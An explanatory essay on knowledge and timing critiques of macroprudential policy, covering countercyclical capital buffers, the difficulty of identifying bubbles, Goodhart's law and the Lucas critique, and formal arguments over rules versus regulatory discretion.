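# Knowledge and timing critiques of macroprudential policy

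## What macroprudential policy does and what its critics object to

Macroprudential policy is regulation that aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable, whereas the older microprudential regulation aims to keep individual banks and other financial firms sound. Governments around the world wrote macroprudential policy into law after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, somewhat hastily according to the legal scholar Keller's *Debiasing Macroprudential Policy* (2019). Much of the policy depends on timing. Authorities tighten the rules for lenders while credit is growing fast and relax them after the boom ends, so that banks enter the downturn with spare capital. Critics argue that officials cannot tell where in a boom they are, that politicians and banks would press them not to act even if they could, and that fixed rules are too crude to replace officials' judgment.

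### Why sound firms can make an unsound system

*A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2011) begins with a single bank that has $100 of assets, financed by insured deposits and $6 of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. In 99.5% of quarters the bank's assets lose no more than 6% of their value, so $6 of capital keeps the chance of failure in any quarter to 0.5%. If the bank loses $2, its capital falls to $4. To restore its 6% capital ratio, it can either raise $2 of new capital or keep the $4 and shrink its assets to $66.67. A supervisor who looks only at this bank has no reason to prefer either option. If only this bank is in trouble, shrinking does little harm, because healthier banks take over the lending.

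Suppose instead that many banks have lost money on the same mortgage securities, and each follows its capital rule by selling some of them. The price falls, which causes new losses for every bank that still holds the securities. At a capital ratio of 6%, each further dollar of lost capital removes the support for almost $17 of assets, so the banks must sell again. Ordinary borrowers also face higher interest rates, because once distressed securities are cheap enough to promise a 20% return, a bank with money to lend will want close to 20% on a new loan.

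Banks have private reasons for getting into this position. A bank in trouble is reluctant to issue new shares, since much of the benefit would go to its existing creditors. Before the trouble starts, short-term debt is cheaper than capital. A bank that borrows more also ignores the damage its forced sales would later do to other holders of the same assets.

*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett, Goodhart and colleagues, 2009) calls the belief that safe banks add up to a safe system a fallacy of composition. Claudio Borio, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gave the fullest early statement of the alternative in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003). He compared a country's banks to the securities in a portfolio. A microprudential supervisor worries about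 the worst losses on each security, while a macroprudential supervisor worries about the worst losses on the whole portfolio, which depend heavily on whether the securities fall together. On this view, a system can be stable even if some firms are unsound, because some failures are too small to hurt the economy. Sound firms can also make the system unstable by protecting themselves in ways that endanger the rest. Borio called such risk endogenous because it comes partly from the participants' behaviour, whereas microprudential regulation treats it as coming from outside.

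He also made a point about timing that explains why macroprudential rules move with the cycle. In a boom, asset prices are high, lenders charge little extra for risk and banks set aside less against bad loans. Most indicators of perceived risk therefore fall, and some are lowest near the peak, when the danger is, in hindsight, greatest. A capital rule based on measured risk will require the least capital when banks should be building up the most.

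### The tools, and how the countercyclical buffer works

The best-known tool is the countercyclical capital buffer, or CCyB, introduced in 2010 by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital. National authorities judge whether credit is growing fast enough to endanger the financial system and set a rate accordingly, usually between 0 and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, counted more heavily the riskier they are). At 2.5%, a bank with risk-weighted assets of $500 billion would need $12.5 billion of extra capital. The Basel Committee's current guidelines, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), give banks up to twelve months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately. A bank that lends in several countries applies an average of their rates, weighted by where its borrowers are. A bank that falls short of the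 requirement faces limits on dividends and other payouts but can otherwise operate normally, as the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* page explains.

Releasing the buffer is the most important part of the scheme. If two of the six percentage points in the earlier example had been a buffer of this sort, the authorities could have lowered the requirement to 4% after the loss, and the bank could have kept its remaining assets and continued lending. The Basel Committee gives this as the buffer's main purpose. Extra capital may also slow the boom by making loans more expensive, which the Committee treats as a welcome side effect. This ranking matters when judging the policy, because a buffer that fails to restrain a boom may still support lending in the bust.

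The Committee starts with the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between the ratio of private credit to national income and its estimated long-run trend. Its formula turns the gap into a suggested rate, but the Committee expects officials to use judgement. Some authorities also set what the Basel Committee (2024) calls a positive neutral rate, which is a rate above zero when they judge risk to be neither low nor high.

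Sectoral capital requirements apply the same idea to one kind of lending, such as mortgages. If a bank has risk-weighted assets of 500, of which 50 are mortgages, a 10% sectoral buffer on mortgages requires it to hold 5 more units of capital, or 1% of its total risk-weighted assets. With such a buffer, regulators can respond to a housing boom without raising the cost of lending to factories, but lending may move into whatever the rule leaves out.

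Loan-to-value limits cap the size of a loan relative to the value of the property. Under a cap of 80%, the buyer of a $300,000 house can borrow at most $240,000 and must find the remaining $60,000 elsewhere. If the borrower later defaults, the house is more likely to cover the debt. The limit immediately and visibly burdens people without savings.

### Four delays

Four delays separate the first build-up of a risk from any benefit of acting on it. Officials must first recognize the risk, but credit and income statistics are mostly quarterly, and the Basel Committee itself warns that the long-run trend in its indicator does not capture turning points well. They must then agree to act. Implementation takes up to a year more because banks receive advance notice. Finally, the measure needs time to take effect, as banks retain profits or issue shares, change the price of their loans, and wait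 for borrowers to respond.

In a hypothetical case, credit begins to grow faster than incomes in January. The first-quarter figures come out in the spring, but a cautious authority waits for two more quarters of data to be sure that the rise is not noise, then votes in December. With full notice, the higher buffer rate takes effect the following December, twenty-three months after the boom began, even though the authority has followed the guidelines. The Committee advises authorities to make decisions at least quarterly so that the buffer is in place before the cycle turns.

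In a downturn the notice period disappears, but the other delays remain. Credit growth tends to lag behind stress, so officials who wait for it to fall will release the buffer late. Market prices move sooner, but the gap between risky and safe interest rates can widen for reasons that have little to do with banks' health. Even a prompt release may achieve little if banks hoard the capital because they expect the requirement to return in a few months. The Committee therefore recommends that authorities announce how long they expect the release to last.

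These delays have different remedies. A shorter notice period reduces only the implementation delay. An automatic rule can eliminate the delay in deciding, but it does not speed up recognition of a problem if the rule relies on a slow indicator.

### Leaning or cleaning

The dispute over whether officials can recognise a boom predates the buffer. Before 2008 it concerned interest rates. Some economists wanted central banks to "lean" against bubbles by raising rates early, while others wanted them to "clean" up by cutting rates after the bubbles burst. The second position was more influential among central bankers and became known as the Greenspan doctrine, after Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

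Greenspan (2002), in *Economic volatility*, a speech given after the collapse of technology shares, said that it was "very difficult to definitively identify a bubble until after the fact". He reasoned from the price of S&P 500 shares, which rose from 15 times earnings in 1995 to nearly 30 times in 2000. A standard valuation formula sets the dividend yield equal to r + b − g, where r is the riskless interest rate, b the extra return that investors demand for holding shares, and g the expected growth of earnings. If companies pay out 60% of their earnings, the yield is 4% at a price of 15 times earnings and 2% at 30 times. If r is unchanged, prices can double relative to earnings only if g rises permanently by two percentage points, b falls by two points, or the two changes together add up to two points. It is impossible to tell from prices alone which has happened, or whether the change is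 reasonable. Greenspan added that if the central bank had a reliable measure of bubbles, private investors would have it too, and a bubble would be unlikely to form.

He also argued that only a rate increase sharp enough to cause a serious contraction would stop a bubble, and that policy should soften the aftermath instead. The Federal Reserve had raised its rate by more than three percentage points in the year to February 1989, by three in the year from February 1994, and by one and a half between mid-1999 and May 2000. Share prices rose after the first two rounds, and the third did little to stop them rising while it was under way.

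Some contemporaries found Greenspan's claim of ignorance too convenient. Gongloff (2002), a reporter for CNN/Money, described material from a private research firm according to which Greenspan had recognised the bubble in the late 1990s and considered acting against it. The charge is weaker than it sounds, because Greenspan admitted in the speech that he had had suspicions, and he quoted his own warning to Congress in July 1999 that euphoria could drive share prices to unsupportable levels. Those suspicions fell well short of the certainty he thought necessary to justify deliberately causing a slump.

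The crisis of 2007–2009 did more to weaken the claim that central banks can clean up after a bubble with little harm to the economy. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *How Should Central Banks Respond to Asset-Price Bubbles?* (2011) cites research showing that the median unemployment rate in advanced economies was five percentage points higher in the decade after severe financial crises. *Should Monetary Policy “Lean or Clean”?* (White 2009) found both parts of the old position seriously deficient: that central banks cannot restrain a bubble as it grows, and that they can clean up after it bursts. The Australian article also separates bubbles fuelled by credit from those driven by optimism alone. The technology bubble did not lead banks to lend more and more against rising prices, and the recession that followed was mild. Credit bubbles do far more harm, but the article argues that they are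 easier to spot, because regulators can see lenders relaxing their standards and credit growing abnormally fast.

That argument led to support for macroprudential tools, which act directly on credit and leave interest rates free to control inflation. In the World Economic Forum's *Why we need more effective macroprudential policy*, Eichengreen cites Sweden as a warning against using interest rates to contain financial excesses. Its central bank began raising rates for this purpose in 2010, and the country slid into deflation.

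Greenspan's doubts apply only partly to the new tools. He was talking about share prices and interest rates, and he asked for near certainty because the remedy he had in mind was a recession. A modest capital buffer does less harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, so officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence, though they still need some.

### Three objections and how they collide

In a post on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, a critic complains that macroprudential policy assumes omniscient regulators. The complaint draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem, the argument that the information needed to direct an economy is dispersed among its members and that no authority can gather it all. Another difficulty is that most credit booms do not end in crisis, even though crises usually follow credit booms, as *Banking Panics as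 Endogenous Disasters and the Welfare Gains from Macroprudential Policy* (2020) points out. Officials who tightened in every boom would therefore raise many false alarms.

How much this matters depends on what officials have to know. Alex Brazier, then a senior official at the Bank of England, had said that regulators should stop trying to predict downturns and ask how bad one could be. The Cato post argues that this is incoherent, since a buffer that moves with the cycle seems to need a forecast of the cycle. Borio had already set out a possible answer. Even if officials can't tell whether a boom will last, they may be able to tell fairly easily that credit and asset prices are well above their usual level, and building up capital at such a time is a form of insurance. This works only if officials can measure the usual level during the boom.

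The political objection is that officials may see the danger but will not act on it. The drawbacks of tightening are immediate and its benefits distant and uncertain, so officials tend to delay, which is known as inaction bias. Keller traces part of the trouble to the lack of a clear target, since a quiet year does not prove that the authority has succeeded in the way that a crisis proves it has failed. Officials also need to tighten when the danger is least apparent, and a loan-to-value cap shuts out young and poorer buyers whom politicians like to help. Eichengreen thought that such caps would cause a fierce political backlash in the United States. The Cato critic adds the problem of capture, in which regulators come to serve the interests of those they regulate. Keller would make officials publish and defend their evidence, which would give them some protection against lobbying and give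 the public something to judge them by.

The third objection is to rules. The credit-to-GDP gap can rise because income has fallen, and a mechanical rule would then require banks to hold more capital in a recession. Borio conceded that simple rules can be blunt and give banks an incentive to arrange their business around them. The Reserve Bank of Australia article defends some discretion because each credit boom may have a new cause.

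Together the objections form a trilemma. If officials read the cycle badly or bend to pressure, the natural remedy is to tie the buffer to a published number. But a number that tracked the last boom may miss the next one, so officials need the power to depart from it. That power makes their ignorance and their exposure to pressure matter again, and although making them independent may weaken the pressure, it does not improve their knowledge.

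Borio described much of this choice in 2003. He wrote that people who see little hope of measuring risk over time tend to favour simple rules, while those who think measurement can improve leave more room for judgement. Brunnermeier and colleagues wanted the policy to rest on rules as far as possible, because supervisors had plenty of discretion before the crisis and the politics of the boom kept them from using it. The Basel Committee settled on guided discretion, in which a published indicator gives a starting point and officials may depart from it if they give reasons. This compromise remains open to all three objections in a milder form, because the indicator may be misleading and officials may use their discretion to delay acting.

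A rule also requires knowledge, because somebody must choose the indicator and the threshold, though they can do so once and outside a boom. Regulators can avoid the timing problem by setting a constant, higher capital requirement, but banks must then hold the extra capital in quiet years too.

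## Theoretical arguments that overseers cannot know the state of the system

Authorities that vary bank capital requirements over the cycle need to know how much danger has built up, and economists have given three reasons to doubt that they can. Hayek held that the facts needed to direct an economy are scattered among its members. Writers on bubbles added that nobody observes the true value from which a bubble is supposed to depart. A more recent argument is that lenders change their behaviour in response to whatever officials measure and regulate. Giving a regulator every bank's loan records would partly answer Hayek's objection, but the regulator would still not know what a house is really worth or how banks will respond to the next rule.

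### Dispersed knowledge

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is about central planning, not banking. Hayek argued that allocating resources would be a matter of logic if one mind knew all the facts about resources, techniques and people's wants, but that no mind can, because much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by using spare space on tramp steamers and an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities. He argued that a planner cannot obtain this knowledge as statistics, because statisticians produce totals by combining things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Totals also look steadier than the underlying activity because they hide constant adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver.

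Hayek thought that prices make better use of scattered knowledge than a central planner can. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and users economise without needing to know which of the two happened. The people who do know act on it, which moves the price and so affects everyone else's decisions.

Applied to credit, the argument counts against any policy that relies on totals. Suppose private credit equals 120% of national income in two countries. In one, households with savings have borrowed to buy homes to live in. In the other, investors without savings have borrowed to buy flats and resell them within a year. Loan officers in both countries know what they have financed, but the ratio doesn't show the difference.

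In *The imprudence of macroprudential policy*, the economist Salter made the most direct use of Hayek against the new regulation. He complained that its advocates never ask whether their advice is "information and incentive compatible", meaning whether regulators could obtain the knowledge it requires and would have reason to use their powers only as intended. He quoted Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who wanted oversight to cover every major part of the financial sector and the links between them. Salter thought this amounted to managing a large share of the capital market from the centre.

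A Cato Institute post goes further and accuses the policy's advocates of rejecting the conclusions of the socialist calculation debate, the twentieth-century dispute over whether a planned economy could allocate resources rationally. Salter concedes that regulators do not face the original problem, which Ludwig von Mises posed for economies without private ownership of the means of production, and claims only that their problem has several parallels with it.

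The first of these is a confusion of risk with uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921. A casino faces risk because it knows the odds, whereas a regulator judging how often a new type of mortgage security will fail faces uncertainty because there is no record from which to calculate them. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein's example of a bank whose losses stay below 6% in 99.5% of quarters assumes risk, since somebody has to know the odds of losses to arrive at the 99.5%.

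Hayek's argument applies more to some tools than to others. A countercyclical buffer does not determine who gets a loan, so loan officers can keep using what they know about their customers. A loan-to-value cap overrides more of that knowledge, since it can stop a bank from lending 90% of the price of a flat to a young doctor whose prospects the bank understands well. However, nobody at an individual bank knows how many other banks hold the same securities and would have to sell them at the same time. A supervisor can find out by collecting data on every bank's holdings, so the dispersal of this kind of knowledge is a reason to have a central authority.

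Hayek's defenders could answer that prices already convey whatever a bank needs to know about other banks, but the usual reply is that prices leave out some costs. McKibbin (2016) lists fire sales among the side effects that might justify macroprudential policy. A manufacturer who uses a ton of tin pays roughly what it was worth to the next user, whereas a bank that finances itself with overnight debt pays nothing for the losses that its forced sales would impose on others.

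That answers the claim that markets left alone already make the best use of what people know, but not the objection from Salter, who summarised the fire-sale argument himself before asking how regulators would act on it. For example, a bank may have to sell $10 billion of securities, of which other firms hold $200 billion. If the sale lowers the price by 2%, the other firms lose $4 billion, and if by 0.5%, they lose $1 billion. Officials who want the bank to bear this cost in advance must estimate how far prices would fall in a panic that has not happened.

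### A value that nobody observes

A bubble is a price above an asset's fundamental value, which is what its future income is worth today. In the standard theory an investor will pay

P = (expected income next year + expected price next year) / R,

where R is one plus the required return. Replacing next year's price with the same formula, again and again, gives the fundamental value F, the sum of all expected future income, discounted at R. F is not the only price that fits. As Taylor (2025), in *Model Based Tests for Asset Price Bubbles*, explains, P can also equal F + B, where B is a bubble that investors expect to grow at the rate R. If the required return is 5%, a buyer will knowingly overpay by $100 so long as the expected overpayment next year is $105. If there is a 10% chance each year that the bubble will burst completely, it must grow to about $117 in the years when it survives.

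Officials observe P but not F or B, which is the difficulty Greenspan described for shares. For example, a house sells for $300,000 and will earn $12,000 in rent next year. If rents grow at a constant rate g and investors require a return r, its fundamental value is $12,000 / (r − g). If r exceeds g by five percentage points, the house is worth $240,000 and its price is 25% too high. If the difference is four points, the house is worth exactly its price. If it is three points, the house is worth $400,000 and is underpriced. Nobody knows how fast rents will grow over the coming decades, and moving the estimate of r − g one point above or below four makes the same price look like a bubble or a bargain.

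Every test for a bubble therefore tests two hypotheses together, that there is no bubble and that the tester's model of value is correct. If the data contradict them, either could be wrong. Eugene Fama made the same point in 1970 about tests of whether markets price assets efficiently. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, consider this point at least as important as Fama's definition of efficiency.

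More data would help only if they separated bubbles from prices justified by fundamentals. In *Econometric Tests of Asset Price Bubbles*, Gürkaynak (2005) found that for each paper that detected a bubble, another fitted the data equally well without one, often by letting fundamentals change over time. For instance, investors may have given a new technology a one-in-five chance of transforming profits. If it never does, share prices rise and then collapse as they would in a bubble, although no one made a mistake. The same difficulty prevents anyone from proving that there was no bubble, so it does not support the view that market prices are right.

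Some economists accept all this and still want officials to respond to extreme prices. Frydman and Goldberg (2009), in *Financial Markets and the State*, agree with Hayek that neither an economist nor the market can get asset prices exactly right, and they think trying to remove every swing would destroy the market's ability to direct capital to new ventures. But prices tend to swing around historical benchmarks. The German mark, for example, moved more than 40% away from one such benchmark against the dollar, for three years or longer, at least once in each decade of floating exchange rates. Frydman and Goldberg would have the state announce a range as guidance and lean cautiously against excessive departures. Officials would then need to know only a plausible range, not the true value. Frydman and Goldberg admit that nobody knows precisely how wide the range should be or how it changes,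 so a prudent authority would have to set it wide and would notice only the largest swings.

### Recognising a boom in time

In *Monetary Policy, Bubbles, and the Knowledge Problem*, Posen (2011), then a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, argued that a central bank can successfully lean against bubbles only if three conditions hold. Officials must be able to identify a bubble early enough, their instruments must affect asset prices dependably, and stopping the bubble must be worth the lost output. He concentrated on the first condition.

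He and two colleagues listed booms in house and share prices in 17 developed economies since the 1970s, using two definitions of a boom. One required sustained price growth well above its recent average, and the other required a sustained departure of prices from a trend.

| Definition of a boom | Property booms | Followed by a bust within two years | Share-price booms | Followed by a bust within two years |
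|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually fast growth | 42 | 16 (38%) | 50 | 12 (24%) |
| Large gap from trend | 30 | 11 (37%) | 51 | 13 (25%) |

Posen concluded that officials who reacted to prices alone would stop several times as many harmless booms as dangerous ones. His figures support this for shares, where about three booms in four had no bust soon afterwards. For property, booms without a bust outnumbered those with one by less than two to one. Even the property booms without a bust were not clearly harmless, because Posen found that, unlike booms in shares, they did not go with good economic growth. Since macroprudential tools mostly deal with credit, much of it secured on property, his figures weaken the case for them less than the case for a central bank that reacts to the stock market. The figures are also weak evidence about what officials could achieve by looking at debt as well as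 prices, though few of the advance indicators that his team tried caught even half of the booms.

Posen's point about timing is stronger. Under his definitions, a rise in prices counts as a boom only after it has lasted more than four quarters, and he doubted that any central bank would or should act sooner. Yet most share-price booms ended within two years and most property booms within three. If an authority recognised a property boom after fifteen months and gave banks the full year's notice of a higher capital buffer, the extra capital would not be in force until twenty-seven months into the boom, when many booms would be nearly over. Posen extended the warning to discretionary macroprudential policy because it concerns the ability to recognise a boom, whatever instrument is used.

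The extension holds for a policy that aims to stop booms. If the main purpose is to have capital ready for the bust, a buffer that arrives in month 27 of a three-year boom is still in time to absorb losses, though it does little to restrain lending. Posen preferred a tax on property sales that rises and falls automatically with the cycle. This would remove the delay in deciding, but somebody would still have to choose the measure of the cycle that sets the tax.

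### Risk that responds to the regulator

Stellinga (2019), in *The open-endedness of macroprudential policy*, starts from Borio's view that financial risk is endogenous, meaning that it comes partly from participants' reactions to one another, and argues that this makes countercyclical policy extremely hard to design. Lenders who expect house prices to rise lend more, which helps raise prices. New products and institutions keep changing the system, so an indicator fitted to the last crisis may miss the next. The system can also pass a threshold without visible warning, after which small losses lead to further losses.

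The European Systemic Risk Board, which the European Union created after the crisis to watch for such dangers, is an example. An official report had called for an early-warning system, but the Board's regular "risk dashboard" carries a notice on its first page that it is not one. The Board also worked on a colour-coded map of risks but decided to keep it for internal use. One European policymaker told Stellinga that many of the indicators had turned green just when officials were most worried, because they reflected past crises.

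Even a good indicator may deteriorate once officials rely on it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Koppl (2022), in *The Cacophony within Law and Macroeconomics*, explains why the law applies to people and not to machines. Pressing a brake pedal slows a car however often the driver does it, because brakes do not form expectations. Opera singers paid by the decibel, by contrast, would sing loudly and out of tune.

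*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant 2018) distinguishes several failures that go by that name, and at least two matter here. One is evasion. Suppose an authority raises the buffer when bank loans exceed their trend by ten points of national income. If the excess reaches twelve points, banks could sell loans worth five points to investment funds. The measured excess would then fall to seven and the buffer would stay at zero, while households would owe as much as before. A broader measure of credit would prevent this particular form of evasion.

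An indicator can also stop predicting crises because the policy works. If high credit growth used to precede crises, and officials now respond to it by requiring banks to hold enough capital to prevent them, the correlation will disappear. Someone who looked only at the later data would conclude that the indicator was useless. A broken correlation is therefore weak evidence that a policy has failed, but it also makes it difficult to show that the policy has worked.

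The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, concerns forecasts of a policy's effects. People's decisions depend on the policy they expect, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The standard example is unemployment and inflation. Suppose unemployment falls by half a point for each point of inflation above what people expect. Using data from a period when everyone expects 2%, a forecaster would predict that 6% inflation would lower unemployment by two points. But once the government makes 6% its regular policy, people come to expect it and the benefit disappears.

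The same could happen with mortgages. If past limits on loans relative to property values came as a surprise and cut house purchases by 10%, officials can't assume that a limit announced six months ahead will have the same effect, because buyers may hurry to borrow before it starts. Lucas's point leaves room for better forecasts, since economists can try to model how borrowers decide and predict their response to the new rule. Koppl is less hopeful because he thinks some ways of exploiting a rule are unpredictable.

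Relying on officials' judgement instead of a published indicator makes evasion harder, but investors may then think the authority knows something they don't. The European Systemic Risk Board warned that markets could take the release of a buffer as an official declaration of a crisis. Similarly, if regulators make every bank measure risk with the same cautious model, the banks may all sell the same assets when the model's reading changes.

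Stellinga's evidence, which comes from policy documents and confidential interviews, is strongest on why officials designed such a loose policy. It shows what regulators feared, but does not measure how quickly any indicator lost its value. Regulators also have a reason to describe the problem as insoluble, since that excuses a cautious reform and leaves them free to use their own judgement. People may also react only partly, because moving loans off a balance sheet costs money, so an indicator can lose some accuracy and remain useful.

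### Acting on poor information

Defenders of macroprudential policy often point out that central banks also rely on uncertain estimates when they set interest rates, such as estimates of how much the economy could produce without raising inflation. Few people conclude that central banks should stop setting rates. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a policy needs precise knowledge. It will not persuade Koppl, who regards advice on the best monetary policy as useless too, and it does not show that financial risk is as easy to judge as inflation.

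There are good reasons to think macroprudential policy is harder than monetary policy. Danielsson (2016), in *The fatal flaw in macropru*, notes that monetary policy has a single measure (inflation), two main tools and decades of research behind it. SUERF's *On implementing macroprudential policy* adds that the public can understand inflation figures, whereas no simple indicator adequately represents the risk to a whole financial system. Barwell complained that officials were not applying to macroprudential policy the discipline they try to apply to interest rates, which requires them to state explicitly how harmful each bad outcome is and to model how the instrument works. The greatest difference may be how soon officials can discover their mistakes. A central bank that misjudges the economy can usually see inflation miss its target within a few years, but an authority that sets a buffer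 too low may see nothing wrong for twenty years.

Making banks more resilient avoids much of the difficulty. A bank with $100 of assets and $6 of capital fails if it loses $8, while one with $10 of capital survives, whether the loss came from a bubble, a war or a fraud. Some critics of countercyclical policy favour this approach. Malz, writing for the Cato Institute, proposed higher capital standards as a step towards ending government guarantees for banks. A permanent capital requirement almost completely answers the objection about bubbles, because nobody has to identify one, and it removes Posen's problem of timing. Hayek's objection becomes much weaker, though officials still need a rough idea of how large losses could be and what the capital costs. Endogenous risk remains, because banks can shift towards assets that the rules treat as safer than they are, and lending can move to firms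 outside the rules.

Officials who set a buffer at zero are also judging that the risk does not justify the cost of extra protection. But doubt about a policy's effects is a respectable reason for caution, as the economist William Brainard showed. Suppose officials want to offset a danger of size g, and a buffer of size x offsets bx of it, where b has mean m and variance v. The buffer that minimises the expected squared difference between g and bx is mg / (m² + v). If m is 1, officials choose a buffer of g when they are certain of its effect (v = 0), but only 0.8g when v is 0.25.

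Bahaj and Foulis (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy under Uncertainty*, show that this conclusion need not hold in richer models, for example when the policymaker's objectives are lopsided or some risks cannot be quantified. If a buffer costs 1 whether or not a crisis occurs but would prevent a loss of 20 in a crisis, it is worth having whenever the chance of a crisis exceeds 5%. With costs this lopsided, officials can be very unsure whether the chance is 10% or 40% and still know that the buffer is worthwhile.

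This reply refutes the idea that ignorance always favours waiting, whether the relevant facts are dispersed or the relevant value is unobservable. It is weaker against endogenous risk, because a 5% threshold assumes that the buffer will help. If an announcement could itself start a panic, officials may not know whether acting would reduce the danger or increase it. This is a serious concern for decisions made during a crisis, but much less so for a modest increase announced a year ahead in a calm market.

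## Formal models of rules and discretion

Officials who understood the financial system perfectly might still do better by following a rule. Kydland and Prescott's argument for this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) does not rely on the ignorance that critics of macroprudential policy usually stress. Milton Friedman had defended rules in 1948 because policymakers do not know when, or how strongly, their measures will work. Kydland and Prescott assumed that policymakers do know these things, and that everyone agrees on what society wants. Even then, people act today on what they expect officials to do later, and officials who decide case by case have no reason to consider that effect.

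### Promises that officials would rather not keep

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. If the government could commit to never building levees, people would stay away. But once houses are there, protecting them is worth the expense. People know this, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees.

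A simplified version of their proof has two dates. People first make a decision x, and the government then chooses a policy p. Welfare is S(x, p). By the second date x is fixed, so the government chooses the p at which

∂S/∂p = 0.

A government that could bind itself at the first date would allow for the effect of the expected policy on people's decision, x = X(p). It would choose the p at which

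∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dX/dp) = 0.

The two conditions agree only if the expected policy does not affect the earlier decision, or if a small change in that decision does not affect welfare. Otherwise, the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes, which economists call time inconsistency. An announcement alone does not help, because people can work out what the government will want to do later.

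Kydland and Prescott applied the argument to inflation and found that discretion raises inflation without lowering unemployment. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), this work moved economists' attention from single decisions to the design of institutions, and the central bank reforms of the 1990s grew out of it.

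A bank regulator can face the same problem. Suppose it announces that it will tighten capital requirements if banks expand their lending rapidly. The numbers below are invented.

| What banks do | What the regulator does | Expected crisis loss | Cost of tightening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Expand | Waits | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Expand | Tightens | 8 | 3 | 11 |

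If banks believe the announcement, they limit their lending because the extra loans would be unprofitable under tighter rules, and the total is 4. But once banks have expanded, tightening costs 3 and reduces the expected loss by only 2, so a regulator who wants only to minimize the total will wait. Banks foresee this and expand, and the total is 10.

The result depends on late tightening achieving little. If late tightening cut the expected loss from 10 to 5, the regulator would tighten anyway, and the threat would be believable without a rule. This matters for the countercyclical buffer because capital raised late in a boom can still absorb losses. Time inconsistency is therefore a stronger argument for binding officials when a measure is meant to discourage lending than when it is meant to make banks resilient.

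Kydland and Prescott also simulated officials who adjust a tax credit for business investment. The officials estimate how firms invest and choose the best policy for that behaviour. Firms then adapt to the policy, so the officials estimate again. In one simulation, the first two rounds made the economy steadier, but later rounds left it performing clearly worse than if the officials had never varied the credit. In another, the swings grew with every round. Most of the simulations eventually settled on a policy, but it always performed worse than some simple rule. The simulations illustrate a danger for regulators who refit their models after each boom, but the numerical results depend on assumptions about investment that do not carry over to bank lending.

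They recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and suggested that new rules take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. Such a delay could apply to changes in the formula for a capital buffer, but delaying the buffer's release in a crisis would be disastrous. A rule can still provide for that release. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may prescribe the same action in all circumstances or set out different responses in advance. A constant capital requirement is the first kind of rule, and a buffer that rises and falls by formula is the second.

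### Why officials may prefer to wait

The regulator in the table weighs costs and benefits as the public would, but an official with inaction bias may wait even when the public would gain from tightening. If tightening costs 3 and lowers the expected loss by 5, the public gains 2. If half of the 5 will arrive after the official leaves office and he ignores that half, he compares a cost of 3 with a benefit of 2.5 and waits.

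Central bankers who set interest rates also impose costs now for benefits later, but several things make waiting more tempting for a macroprudential authority. In *Rules, Discretion, and Macro-Prudential Policy*, Agur and Sharma (2013) expected the politics of macroprudential policy to be difficult, and in a later article they compared the policy with controlling inflation. A lobby can't easily claim that the central bank has measured inflation wrongly, and has little reason to try, because higher interest rates affect the general public. Measures of systemic risk are open to dispute, and macroprudential tightening singles out the financial sector, which has the money and influence to dispute them.

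Some of the borrowers who lose are also easy to identify. Buyers know when a loan-to-value cap has shut them out, but the people it saves from a later default do not know that it did. This differs from monetary policy only in degree, since a homeowner with a variable-rate mortgage also notices when the central bank raises rates.

Even a policy that greatly reduces the risk of a crisis is hard to evaluate, because no one can observe the crises it prevented. Suppose a buffer reduces the chance of a crisis from 5% to 3% a year. The chance of twenty years without a crisis would rise from 36% to 54%. Twenty quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that the buffer had worked, and its opponents could use them to argue that it was unnecessary.

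The economist Griffith-Jones (2014) pointed out in a talk that a regulator who calls for restraint during a boom has few allies, because politicians are gaining popularity, bankers are making profits and ordinary people are enjoying higher wages and employment. Agur and Sharma add that central banks may put off tightening because they know they can lend to troubled firms in an emergency. Banks that expect these loans have less reason to be careful, just as people who expect levees have less reason to avoid building on a flood plain.

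None of this proves that the bias is large. Officials who have just lived through a crisis may fear blame for the next one and tighten too much. Inaction can also mean failing to release a buffer in a downturn, which leaves requirements too strict.

Giving a second authority the power to tighten policy but not loosen it can offset a leaning towards leniency. DNB, the Dutch central bank, listed inaction bias among the unsettled questions of the new policy shortly before the European Central Bank gained power to tighten national measures. That arrangement can correct some delays, but it doesn't make either authority's reading of the cycle more accurate. Other European requirements reinforce the leaning towards leniency. Agur and Sharma note that national authorities must justify discretionary measures to the European Union, although there is no agreed standard for measuring the relevant risk.

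### Accuracy against bias

In *Countercyclical capital regulation*, Kowalik (2011) compared a fixed rule with official discretion in setting capital requirements for American banks. He began with the slow recovery after 2009, when banks that needed to rebuild their capital were reluctant to lend. He argued that whether countercyclical requirements would support lending in the next recession depended on how regulators implemented them, and concluded that a rule had more advantages than discretion.

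Agur and Sharma doubted that anyone could write a good enough rule, which would have to state in advance which event leads to which action. No measure of systemic risk is as clear as inflation, and there are few past cases from which to learn how strong the action should be. A rule that linked many indicators to many tools would also be hard to calibrate and to explain to the public. They also distrusted discretion, because it gives the industry and politicians an opening to resist. If several agencies share the decision, lobbyists have more places to apply pressure.

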